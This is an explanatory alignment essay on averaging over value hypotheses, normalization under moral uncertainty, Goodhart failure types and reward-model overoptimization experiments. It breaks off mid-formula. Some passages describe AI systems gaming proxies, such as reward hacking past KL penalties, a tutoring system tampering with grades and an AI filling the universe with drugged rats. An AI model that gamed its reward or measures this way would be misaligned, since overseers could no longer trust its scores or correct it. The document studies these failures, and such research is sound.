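Both theories have a variance of 54, so they are already on a common scale. An agent that is 39% sure of the first theory scores A at 13.1 and D at 13.4, and chooses D. Now suppose the agent counts doing D with its left arm and doing D with its right arm as two options. The variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Rescaling to equal variance shrinks the second theory's scores by about 5% relative to the first's, so A now wins, although the only change was to count D twice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a size, so that two versions of D share the size of one. This works, but someone has to assign sizes to all the options.

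Armstrong's main worry about equal variance is that irrelevant information affects it. Suppose a policy scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, so the standard deviation across the two policies is 0.5. If the agent will first see whether a distant star looks slightly red or blue, a policy has to specify a choice for each colour. With equally likely colours, the four policies score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the standard deviation falls to 0.35. Equal variance then scales the function up by 41%. Hypotheses whose utility depends mainly on situations in which the star is visible therefore gain influence over the rest, although no hypothesis assigns value to the star.

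### Options that nobody would choose

Equal range has a serious defect of its own. Suppose an agent gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two hypotheses. Option A scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and option B the reverse. Both hypotheses already run from 0 to 1, so equal range changes nothing and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the agent also has an option D that scores −9 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, the first hypothesis runs from −9 to 1. Equal range then divides its scores by ten, and B wins by 0.4 to 0.06.

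| Option | First hypothesis, rescaled | Second hypothesis | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding D switches the choice from A to B, even though D is no better than A or B under either hypothesis and much worse than both under the first. D is so bad under the first hypothesis that the difference between A and B now looks small on that hypothesis's scale. Armstrong suspects that a scale which depends on the worst case is open to extortion. In this example, someone who prefers B could get it by giving the agent a way to do D. Equal variance also switches from A to B because D widens the first hypothesis's spread, and max-mean switches because D lowers its mean.

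The random dictator method does not have this problem, because it depends only on options that are best under some hypothesis. The lottery picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, whether or not D exists. But the method favours hypotheses that are more probable. The first hypothesis loses only 0.4 when the lottery replaces its best option, while the second loses 0.6. Dividing each hypothesis's probability by its loss gives weighted scores of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for A and 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 for B, which turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 2.25 to 1. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. Armstrong noticed this double counting and suggested using the square root of each probability, but found that such fixes make the scale jump in some cases. He was not sure how much the problem matters.

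Fixing the scales once, over every decision the agent might ever face, also stops D from reversing the choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a broad normalization and prefer it to a narrow one, which covers only the options at hand. Narrow methods can produce cyclic choices. Suppose three equally probable hypotheses rank three options X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. When only two options are available, a narrow method gives every hypothesis the same range, so the agent follows the majority and chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important under every hypothesis. Between two options, narrow equal range gives a pinprick under one hypothesis the same weight as a million deaths under another.

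But a broad scale is hard to use, since the agent would have to know where an option stands among everything it might ever do. Partly for this reason, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively choose the narrow version for theories with no true common scale, although MacAskill and Ord had favoured the broad one in their work with Cotton-Barratt. There is more reason to use the broad version for an AI system with a fixed goal, because a goal whose weights change with the available options is not a single utility function.

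### Fanaticism

In the extreme form of scale dependence, which the literature on moral uncertainty calls fanaticism, a theory with a tiny probability determines nearly every decision because its stakes are enormous. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who gives a probability of one in a million to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does at least as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life is worth the same under this theory as under utilitarianism, lying is as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person should never lie, even to save everyone on Earth.

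An infinite penalty causes a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, but gives a small probability to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Lying then has an expected value of minus infinity. But Doug should also give some probability to a theory on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong, and to theories on which either act is infinitely right. The expected values of both acts are then undefined, so he cannot choose between them by maximizing expected value.

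MacAskill and colleagues reject the suggestion that a reasonable person would give such theories zero probability, since then no evidence could ever count in the theories' favour. Their main reply is that the problem is not specific to moral uncertainty. Anyone who gives any probability to an infinitely good afterlife faces it too, and they think that whatever solves that problem will probably solve this one. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They add that infinite stakes do not determine the scale. A life could have the same value under both of Doug's theories, with lying infinitely bad under absolutism, or lying could be equally bad under both, with a life counting for almost nothing under absolutism. In their calculation, Doug should lie if his probability for the second reading of utilitarianism is at least a ninety-ninth of his probability for absolutism.

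The standard response is to give every utility function an upper and a lower bound, so that a tiny probability can contribute only a tiny amount. But suppose that n happy lives in all of history have a value of n / (n + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. Adding a million happy lives today is then worth 25 times as much if history contained 10 billion happy lives as if it contained 90 billion, so a decision today can depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection, and add that an agent close to its upper bound makes bizarre choices, such as refusing nearly any risk for the sake of further gains, however large. Bounds also don't stop one function from dominating another unless they are comparable. A function with a limit of 1,000 will dominate one with a limit of 1, as in the example of 0.99 against 10. Giving all the hypotheses the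 same bounds amounts to equal range over every conceivable outcome, which is what forced Sophie to tell the truth.

In the parliamentary approach, the agent imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote over what to do, so the agent doesn't have to add up utilities. A delegate needs to know only how its own theory ranks the options and gambles. Multiplying all of that theory's scores by 1,000 changes none of the trades the delegate would accept, so a theory can't gain influence by having large scores. The theory that forbids lying would have one delegate in a million and could not block a lie. Demski's weighted product is also unaffected by units, because multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by a constant multiplies every option's product by the same factor.

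Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that linear exchange rates, parliaments and functions that favour whichever objective is doing worst all contain a version of the exchange-rate problem. In one of his examples, a system combines total and average welfare at a rate that seems sensible for the present population. New technology then allows a far larger population, and average welfare hardly affects the outcome. This is a decisive objection to a fixed rate, but it is less clear that it applies to a parliament, whose delegates would bargain anew as circumstances changed. Designers would still have to choose the parliament's rules, however, and these would settle the trade-offs between theories, as exchange rates did before. If a simple majority decides everything, a theory with 51% of the seats never has to compromise. If the delegates must reach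 agreement, the result depends on what happens when they fail.

Eckersley prefers objectives that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, so that a system can ask for human supervision when it encounters such a pair. For moral theories, a commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly proposed giving each theory a share of the resources today and leaving most of the bargaining until people better understand how to do it. Both ideas suit an agent that can wait or ask, but offer little to one that must act now on a fixed mixture.

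### Testing Armstrong's cure

Normalization does what Armstrong wants in the case he describes. If one hypothesis yields ten points per unit of resources and another yields one, scaling both to the same range gives them the same slope, and the easy hypothesis loses its advantage. But normalization depends only on the shape of a function, so it gives no way to distinguish a hypothesis whose numbers are large because of careless units from one under which the stakes really are high.

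In the house example, the other hypotheses, combined into one, give one point per degree, with scores from 0 to 25. Scores under the dissenting hypothesis run from −125 to 10. Scaling both to an equal range divides the first set of scores by 25 and the second by 135. Each degree above 25 then gains 1/25 under the combined hypothesis and loses 9/135 = 1/15 under the dissenting one, so the loss is only 1.67 times the gain instead of nine times. The dissenting hypothesis must therefore have more weight to stop the agent at 25 degrees.

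| Method | Weight that stops the agent at 25 degrees |
|---|---|
| No rescaling | more than 10% |
| Max-mean | more than 27% |
| Equal range | more than 37.5% |
| Equal variance | more than 40% |
| Random dictator | more than 50% |

An agent that gives the dissenting hypothesis a weight of 20% keeps the house at 25 degrees without normalization and heats it to 40 with any of these methods. If heatstroke is a real danger, normalization has led the agent to override the only hypothesis that accounts for it.

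The effect also grows with the agent's power. If the heater stops at 30 degrees, the dissenting hypothesis needs a weight of 25% under equal range to hold the temperature at 25. The required weight rises to 37.5% with a limit of 40 and to almost 44% with a limit of 60. A stronger heater makes worse disasters possible, which widens the dissenting hypothesis's range and so shrinks the other utility differences under that hypothesis. Option D had the same effect, but here the agent itself makes the terrible option available and may then choose it.

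The original exchange rate had some support, because both hypotheses fit the same records and value each degree between 15 and 25 at one point. This suggests matching hypotheses where they agree instead of matching their extremes. But the match is not always unique. If utility under the first hypothesis is instead ln(1 + x), where x is the number of degrees above 15, a degree is worth 1 at the bottom of the tested range and 1/11 at the top. Matching the hypotheses at 25 degrees rather than 15 would then make the first one eleven times as influential. MacAskill and colleagues find the same difficulty with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a theory that gives more weight to people who are worse off. In their example, a drug gives each patient nine more years, and the prioritarian function is a square root. Matching the theories on the value of saving a 16-year-old makes one prioritarian unit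 equal to 9 utilitarian ones, while matching them on a 64-year-old makes it equal to about 16.5.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that when theories are truly comparable, no statistic of their scores can determine their relative scale. They hold that a theory and the same theory with its stakes multiplied by k are different theories, and that people must decide how probable each one is. Sophie, for example, might once have believed that her family mattered more than strangers, but now suspect that everyone matters equally. She could think that strangers matter as much as she believed her family did, or that her family matters as little as she believed strangers did. Her reasons for changing her mind are evidence for one or the other. An AI system taking this approach would treat the scale as another thing to learn about people, using information that normalization discards.

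Averaging over possible scales can give conflicting answers about which hypothesis matters more. Suppose an agent thinks a point under hypothesis V is equally likely to be worth ten points or a tenth of a point under hypothesis U. Measured in U's points, a V point is worth 5.05 on average, so V looks more important. But measured in V's points, a U point is also worth 5.05 on average, so U looks more important. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by positing a universal scale for all comparable theories. A designer without access to that scale has to choose which hypothesis's points to use as the unit, and that choice can decide the outcome.

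The timing of normalization also matters. A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post asked what happens if the agent normalizes before it knows how large the universe is. Suppose it assigns a 99.9% chance to a universe that can support only 1,000 lives and a 0.1% chance to one that can support a billion. The average stakes under total utilitarianism are about a million lives, which the agent sets to 1. If it then learns that the universe is large, the stakes rise to about 1,000 and total utilitarianism dominates its decisions. If it learns that the universe is small, they fall to 0.001 and the theory has little influence. Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size, but noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes, where it has the most at stake, and more in small ones.

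Normalization also leaves all-or-nothing choices in place. Armstrong's robot makes one even though its two reward functions already have equal ranges. When linear hypotheses with equal ranges compete for the same resources, the most probable one gets everything, and that hypothesis may be too simple. If the true utility function has a probability of 5% and a simple rival has 10%, the rival gets everything after normalization, even if people have far more at stake under the true one.

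## Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures

When designers make mistakes in scaling the value hypotheses, an averaging agent tends to serve the hypothesis whose scale they overstated most. More generally, an agent that looks for high scores also finds large errors. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this pattern regressional and distinguish it from three other ways optimizing a proxy goes wrong. In an extremal failure, hard optimization leads to unusual situations where the proxy no longer tracks the true utility. In a causal failure, the agent's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the true utility, and in an adversarial failure someone with different goals breaks it. The types often occur together, but averaging over value hypotheses helps much more with some than with others.

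### Regressional failures

In the simplest model, a proxy score is the true utility plus random noise, and an agent that picks the highest score suffers the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this regressional failure the most basic type and say it is unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the highest-scoring options.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, though not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007, they corrected an error in their simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the noise, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of its choice by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally reported. At a spacing of three standard deviations, it picks the best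 option 98% of the time and overestimates by only 0.07.

Bayes' rule tells the agent how far to lower each score. Suppose that the true utilities of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that a score s contains normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². The probability density of a true utility v, given the score, is proportional to

exp(−(v − m)² / 2τ²) · exp(−(s − v)² / 2σ²).

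This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where (v − m) / τ² = (s − v) / σ². Solving for v gives

E[v | s] = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (s − m).

Statisticians call this shrinkage. *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) describes such an estimate as a weighted average of the observation and the overall mean, and notes that extreme observations move the most.

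Let the true utilities have mean 0 and variance 1. An option with a score of 3 and a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected utility of 3 / 1.25 = 2.4. An option with a score of 5 and a noise variance of 4 has an expected utility of 5 / 5 = 1. An agent that maximizes the posterior mean and knows both variances picks the first option. An agent that also maximizes the posterior mean, but wrongly assumes the second score is as precise as the first, values the second option at 5 / 1.25 = 4, picks it, and gets 1 on average.

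Moderate mistakes don't change the choice, because the second option looks better only if the agent puts that option's noise variance below about 1.08, roughly a quarter of the real figure. The agent can also estimate much of what it needs from the scores themselves. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. The first estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each contains an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of those nine.

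Someone who doesn't know this can still work out that the box marked 60 is a bad choice. The nine numbers have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5. That leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the shrinkage factor is 5 / 71.5 = 0.07. The box marked 60 is therefore worth about 49.4, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice.

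This kind of correction also works outside toy problems. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* reports that its method reduced bias more than existing methods in real evaluations at Meta, and that this advantage held even when its modelling assumptions were substantially violated. Armstrong's advice to account for uncertainty has its best practical record against regressional failure.

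### Calibration

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that calibration addresses regressional failure better than Bayesian updating alone. If the agent above is certain that every score has a noise variance of 0.25, it will keep predicting 4 for options with a score of 5, even if their true values keep averaging 1. A calibrated learner would lower its prediction.

A reader asked Demski why an overestimate matters if the agent picks the best option anyway. He replied that a single correction just before the final choice would make no difference if it kept the options in the same order. But an agent also makes decisions along the way, such as whether to give up points to keep access to a group of options. If the agent has nothing better to do and expects 4 points from a group that brings 1, it will give up 3 points for access and lose 2 overall.

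Calibration removes the predictable disappointment but not every bad choice. Suppose half of the options with a score of 5 are precise, and so worth 4, while the other half are noisy and worth 1. A learner that can't tell them apart will correct its prediction from 4 to 2.5. Its predictions are then right on average, but when it chooses one of these options over another worth 2.4, half the time it gets an option worth only 1.

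### Heavy-tailed errors

The shrinkage formula assumes normal noise, which almost never produces enormous errors. Suppose instead that a clerk types in the scores. In 99% of cases the noise has a variance of 0.25, as before, but in the other 1% the clerk makes a typing error, with a variance of 100. For every score, we then use Bayes' rule to compare two explanations, ordinary noise and a typing error.

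| Score | Expected true utility if the agent allows for typing errors | Expected true utility if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 4.8 |

A score of 5 is much more likely to be a typing error than a sign of an excellent option. The best score to find is about 3.4, and an agent that searches more options for higher scores does worse. An agent that allows for typing errors can search more options without doing worse, because it will pass over the 5s and 6s.

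Because these typing errors are normally distributed, the value of a score eventually rises again, and a score of 100 is worth about 1. This does not happen if the errors have a heavy tail, which means the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Thomas and Kwa (2023) concluded in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that one can optimize without holding back if the errors have light tails but should not optimize too hard if the tails are heavy.

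Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about an agent that picks at random among all options scoring above some threshold, assuming that errors in the score are independent of true utility. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, the average true utility of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and true utility has no upper limit, this average grows without limit. A very high score requires either very high true utility or a very large error, and whichever has the heavier tail is the more probable explanation.

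Such an agent is a quantilizer that samples from an ever smaller top fraction of its base distribution. When errors are heavy-tailed and independent, a very selective quantilizer is therefore about as good as sampling from the base distribution directly.

*AISC team report* shows the same decline in plots of expected true utility against the proxy score. In one set of plots, the noise on each option is normal, but its standard deviation is random, with an average of 0.3, which gives the noise a heavy tail. Expected true utility peaks at fairly modest scores and then decays towards the prior mean. In another plot, which the team call Goodhart's rollercoaster, the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and the curve rises and falls several times. If the true utilities lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 probably comes from a true utility of about 0.4 with little error, while a score of 0.6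 probably comes from a true utility of about −0.4 with an error of about 1.

These curves are posterior means, so an agent that maximizes them loses nothing it could have avoided. But the agent has to know the shape of the tail, and it has very little data on that. If the agent checks 50 of the clerk's scores against the true utilities, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains a typing error. In that case, it would have good reason to think the noise variance is 0.25 and would choose the 6.

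#### When errors depend on the true utility

Independent errors are a convenient assumption and often a false one. Options that exploit a flaw in a questionnaire, for instance, may well be worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If true utility and noise are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance c, expected true utility at high scores is close to

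(τ² + c) / (τ² + σ² + 2c) · s.

They prove that when true utility varies more than the noise, harder optimization keeps raising true utility regardless of the covariance. They call this case benign, although the correlation between score and true utility among the selected options falls to zero.

The fraction can become negative when the noise varies more. With τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.5 / 2 = −0.25, so an option with a score of 5 has an expected value of −1.25. An agent that knows both variances but assumes independence values the option at 1. The agent goes wrong only because it ignores that large errors tend to occur on bad options, since both variances are correct and no tail is heavy.

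Dependence between true utility and error can also reverse the rule that heavier tails are worse. That rule goes back to work such as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, true utility is never negative and the largest errors occur where it is close to zero. As the threshold m rises, the expected true utility of the selected options shrinks in proportion to 1 / m^(b − 1), where a higher b means a lighter tail and therefore a faster decline. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts expected true utility a hundredfold when b is 3 and a thousandfold when b is 4.

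Their results concern agents that select on the raw score. An averaging agent would need a prior over how errors and true utility vary together, which is hard to specify for designers who use a proxy because they can't observe true utility.

#### Evidence from language models

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually try to limit such errors by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the reward has a heavy tail. The model can give an extra probability of c / t to outputs that score above t, which raises its average score by about c. The penalty for this is roughly

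(c / t) · ln[(c / t) / P(score > t)].

If the score has a heavy tail, ln(1 / P(score > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty goes to zero as t rises. The model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty and no more true utility than before.

The first measurements of whether real reward models have heavy tails are reassuring. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the scores were roughly normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing above 2.24, compared with an average of about 0.33. But these tests measured the tail of the whole score rather than of its error, and covered only two fairly small models. Kwa and colleagues add that the errors are probably not independent of true utility, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

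### Extremal failures

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to extremal failure. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the designers learned a simplified version of it from a limited range. For example, they may fit a straight line because the higher-order terms are tiny in their data. In a change of regime, the relationship is different beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, which changes the link between measured wind and damage. Demski regards extremal failure as the familiar problem of a system meeting conditions unlike its training data, except that the system's own hard optimization leads it into those conditions.

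The difference matters for an averaging agent, because data from the ordinary range can expose an insufficient model but not a change of regime. Suppose true utility is x − 0.01x³ and all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 1, where the line x is never wrong by more than 0.01. True utility peaks at about x = 5.8, falls to zero at 10 and reaches −60 at 20. If each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent needs about 1,000 observations at x = 1 before the odds shift by a factor of 150 towards the curve. A single observation at x = 5, where the line is wrong by 1.25, would be enough to identify the curve.

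If the agent must act before then, its choice of x depends on the weight w that it gives the curve, with the remaining 1 − w on the straight line. The mixture utility is x − 0.01w · x³, which is highest at x ≈ 5.8 / √w.

| Weight on the correct curve | x the agent chooses | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 33% | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 18 | −43 |
| 1% | 58 | −1,867 |

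The agent always stops, because the cubic term eventually dominates, but it stops too late. Realizability holds in every row, yet the result in the last row is a disaster. If no hypothesis had any curvature, the agent would never stop.

Under a change of regime, as in the overheated house, even 1,000 observations would not help, and neither would calibration. Limiting the agent's capabilities can still help, and Marklund and colleagues prove that it can work no matter how little information the designers provide about the true reward.

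### Causal failures

A wind model may correctly show where the wind is strongest, but building enough windmills there will slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant use this example to show that a causal failure doesn't require any uncertainty or misunderstanding about how things used to be related, because the intervention itself changes the relationship.

They distinguish three places where a regulator can intervene. The first is a common cause of the measure and the goal. If two tests are correlated because some students are better at taking tests, training everyone in test-taking will make scores on one test less predictive of scores on the other. The second is a step on the path from the goal to the measure, and the third is the measure itself, as when a teacher changes the grades.

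If all of an agent's value hypotheses are about learning, and it knows that changing a grade teaches nobody anything, it has no reason to change grades. It may have one if some of its hypotheses assign value to the measure itself, or if it mistakes a correlation for a causal effect. Suppose a tutoring system averages k measures of learning with equal weights. An hour of teaching raises each measure by 1, and an hour of tampering raises one of them by 4. Teaching scores 1 and tampering scores 4 / k, so the system tampers if it has two measures and teaches if it has five. But if an hour of tampering raises every measure that can be falsified by 4, the system prefers teaching only if the measures that can't be falsified have more than 75% of the weight.

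In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Manheim argues that weighting several measures, or choosing one at random, greatly reduces causal failures if a significant share of the weight is on something the agent can't game. In his example, designers wrongly think that human good consists entirely of endorphins in the brain, and an AI system fills the universe with drugged rats. He argues that if they instead give endorphins a weight of 50% and put the rest on life satisfaction, the universe would not end up half full of rats, because satisfied people also have plenty of endorphins.

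Demski replied with his example of a paperclip and staple system, and saw no particular reason why it would satisfy both hypotheses. Manheim accepted this in general but thought that causal cases were different, because producing the real cause tends to raise the measures that depend on it, while raising one of those measures does not affect the cause.

This asymmetry can be put in numbers. Let both scales run from 0 to 1, let w be the weight on endorphins, and let s be the endorphin score of a universe full of satisfied people. The rats score w. The people score (1 − w) + w · s, which is higher if

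s > (2w − 1) / w.

If endorphins have 50% of the weight, any endorphins at all in the people are enough. At 60% the people need a third of the rats' endorphins, and at 90% they need 89%. With paperclips and staples, neither product counts towards the other, so s is zero and the more probable hypothesis wins. Manheim is therefore right that the causal link helps, but it helps little when the mistaken measure has most of the weight and is easy to push to extremes. He conceded that endorphins may be too bad a goal for any weighting to fix.

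Manheim suggested testing the idea on random causal graphs, with an agent that controls some of the variables and a measure that correlates with an unobservable goal, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He also pointed to an argument from public policy that using several measures can make cheating so laborious that people find it easier to do the real work. This argument carries over less well to AI, because a capable system might not find cheating laborious.

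### Adversarial failures

The best-known story of this type comes from colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. An adversary can also exploit a proxy without tampering with anything. Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents who select in advance, knowing how someone else will select later. Suppose a buyer receives four equally good proposals, two scored 1 point too high and two scored 1 point too low. In each pair, the supplier would gain from one proposal and lose the same amount from the other. If the buyer picks at random between the two highest-scoring proposals, the supplier's average gain is zero. But if the supplier first withdraws the overrated proposal it dislikes and the underrated one it likes, the buyer always picks the overrated proposal that the supplier wants.

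An agent that maximizes a fixed average is easy to exploit in this way because its choices are predictable. Of the fruit buyer's 100 households, 60 want only apples and 40 want only pears. Suppose the shop knows which are which and wants to get rid of fruit that people don't like, but must offer each household at least 10 of the fruit it wants. The shop offers the apple households 10 apples or 16 pears, which the buyer scores at 6 and 6.4, so the buyer takes the pears. It offers the pear households 10 apples or 10 pears, which the buyer scores at 6 and 4, so the buyer takes the apples. The buyer expects an average of 6.24 points, but every household gets only fruit it doesn't want.

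The buyer's value prior is exactly right for the 100 households, but the buyer has ignored that the offers depend on what each household wants. If it noticed the pattern and always took the other crate, the shop could reverse the pattern. The game-theoretic solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the buyer tosses a coin between the two crates, each household gets 5 points on average whatever the shop does. With an honest shop that always offers 10 of each fruit, this is one point less per household than the average of 6 from buying apples for everyone.

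A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* put a similar case to Armstrong. A vehicle must cross ground where an opponent has hidden a limited number of landmines, some of which may be duds. If the driver can predict where the mines are, or even how probable each position is, averaging works. If not, the driver has to assume that the opponent chose the worst arrangement, and pick a path at random. With one mine and two roads, tossing a coin halves the chance of meeting the mine if the opponent could otherwise predict the driver's choice. The commenter noted that this looks much like the worst-case rule Armstrong's post had argued against.

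Armstrong's position holds if the agent evaluates whole policies, including random ones, and predicts how others will respond to each. The fixed rule then has an expected score of 0 in the dishonest shop and the coin toss has 5, so ordinary expected utility maximization selects the coin. Demski likewise places game theory more or less within Bayesian thinking, but he objects that the simple argument for averaging over utility functions leaves it out. The agent must also know that it has an opponent and understand what the opponent wants.

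Demski adds that the adversary may be inside the system. An agent that searches a rich enough space of hypotheses or programs may find some that pursue their own goals, which researchers call mesa-optimizers. He also thinks the adversarial picture is useful when nobody is hostile, as a way to seek guarantees that hold in every case, even though average performance is somewhat worse. Quantilization, which chooses at random, makes this tradeoff.

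| Type | When averaging over value hypotheses protects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The agent knows how true utilities and errors are distributed, including the tails and any dependence between them | Rare, very large errors that the data have not yet shown |
| Extremal | At least one hypothesis describes the new conditions correctly and has enough weight | Changes of regime that no hypothesis describes, and correct hypotheses with too little weight |
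| Causal | The hypotheses give value to the goal itself and the agent knows what its actions cause, or the goal has enough weight and also raises the other measures | Measures that are cheap to falsify and carry most of the weight |
| Adversarial | The agent predicts how others will respond to its decision rule and can choose at random | Opponents that it doesn't know about or misjudges |

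## Experiments with averaged reward models

People who train language models face a small version of the gardener's problem. They can't write down what makes an answer good, so they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and many different reward models fit the same choices about equally well. An ensemble is a set of k such models, R₁ to Rₖ. Its mean score for an answer a is

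R(a) = (1/k) · Σᵢ Rᵢ(a).

Averaging the scores of k reward models gives a mixture utility in which each model is a value hypothesis with probability 1/k. Researchers can gradually increase the optimization pressure and see when the answers start to get worse.

Ensembles are a crude version of what Armstrong had in mind. Their equal weights don't come from Bayes' rule. The members usually share their training data and differ only in random details of training, so they may cover only a small part of the hypotheses that fit the data. Training on choices between pairs of responses also doesn't determine the absolute level of a reward model's scores, since adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt leaves its predicted choices unchanged. These constants don't affect how the mean ranks responses, but they can affect how the median or lowest score ranks them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues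 (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore trained their reward models to keep scores close to zero.

### The gold-model design

To detect a Goodhart failure, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They scored pairs of answers with this "gold" model and labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores for their answers.

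The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original measures the amount of optimization. For best-of-n this is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

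Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Under best-of-n, the gold score closely followed

d · (α − β · d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score starts at zero, peaks at d = α / 2β, and is back at zero at d = α / β. A developer who goes twice as far as the peak therefore loses everything gained on the way up. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and then tested it on n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so overoptimized less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

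Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because independent normal noise would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Averaging an ensemble is good at removing independent noise, but the fall seems to have another cause.

### Tests in 2026

The gold-model design is still in use with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. After M comparisons, no method can improve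 the average true score by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the original model.

The second term arises because the data cover a limited number of answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so the most anyone can do is pick the best of these, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. For example, if p is 1%, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6σ and 300,000 allow 4.2σ. With 300,000 comparisons, optimizing beyond a divergence of about 8.7 cannot raise the limit.

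The proof doesn't depend on how the comparisons are turned into scores, so it covers the mean of any number of reward models trained on the same data, and even the exact posterior mean. Averaging can bring an agent closer to the limit but can't change the limit. The assumption of independent scores is strong, because real reward models use what they learn about one answer to score similar ones. Still, a formula of the same form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold scores that Aouad and colleagues measured.

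*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested the plain mean on problems with checkable answers, so it needed no gold model. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems, and five reward models and other automated judges scored them. Only about 3% of the answers were correct. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer.

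| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean of the five | 12 |
| Lowest of the five | 13 |
| Score with a penalty for uncertainty | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 13 |

The differences between the mean and the other rules could be due to chance. The mean of five judges chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge picked at random (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality. But every rule missed the correct answer in at least 31 of the 44 problems that had one. The experiment used one task and a weak language model, and Afrin and Shihab warn against generalizing from it.

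Their theory explains why more judges would add little. If k judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean has the same error variance as the mean of

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

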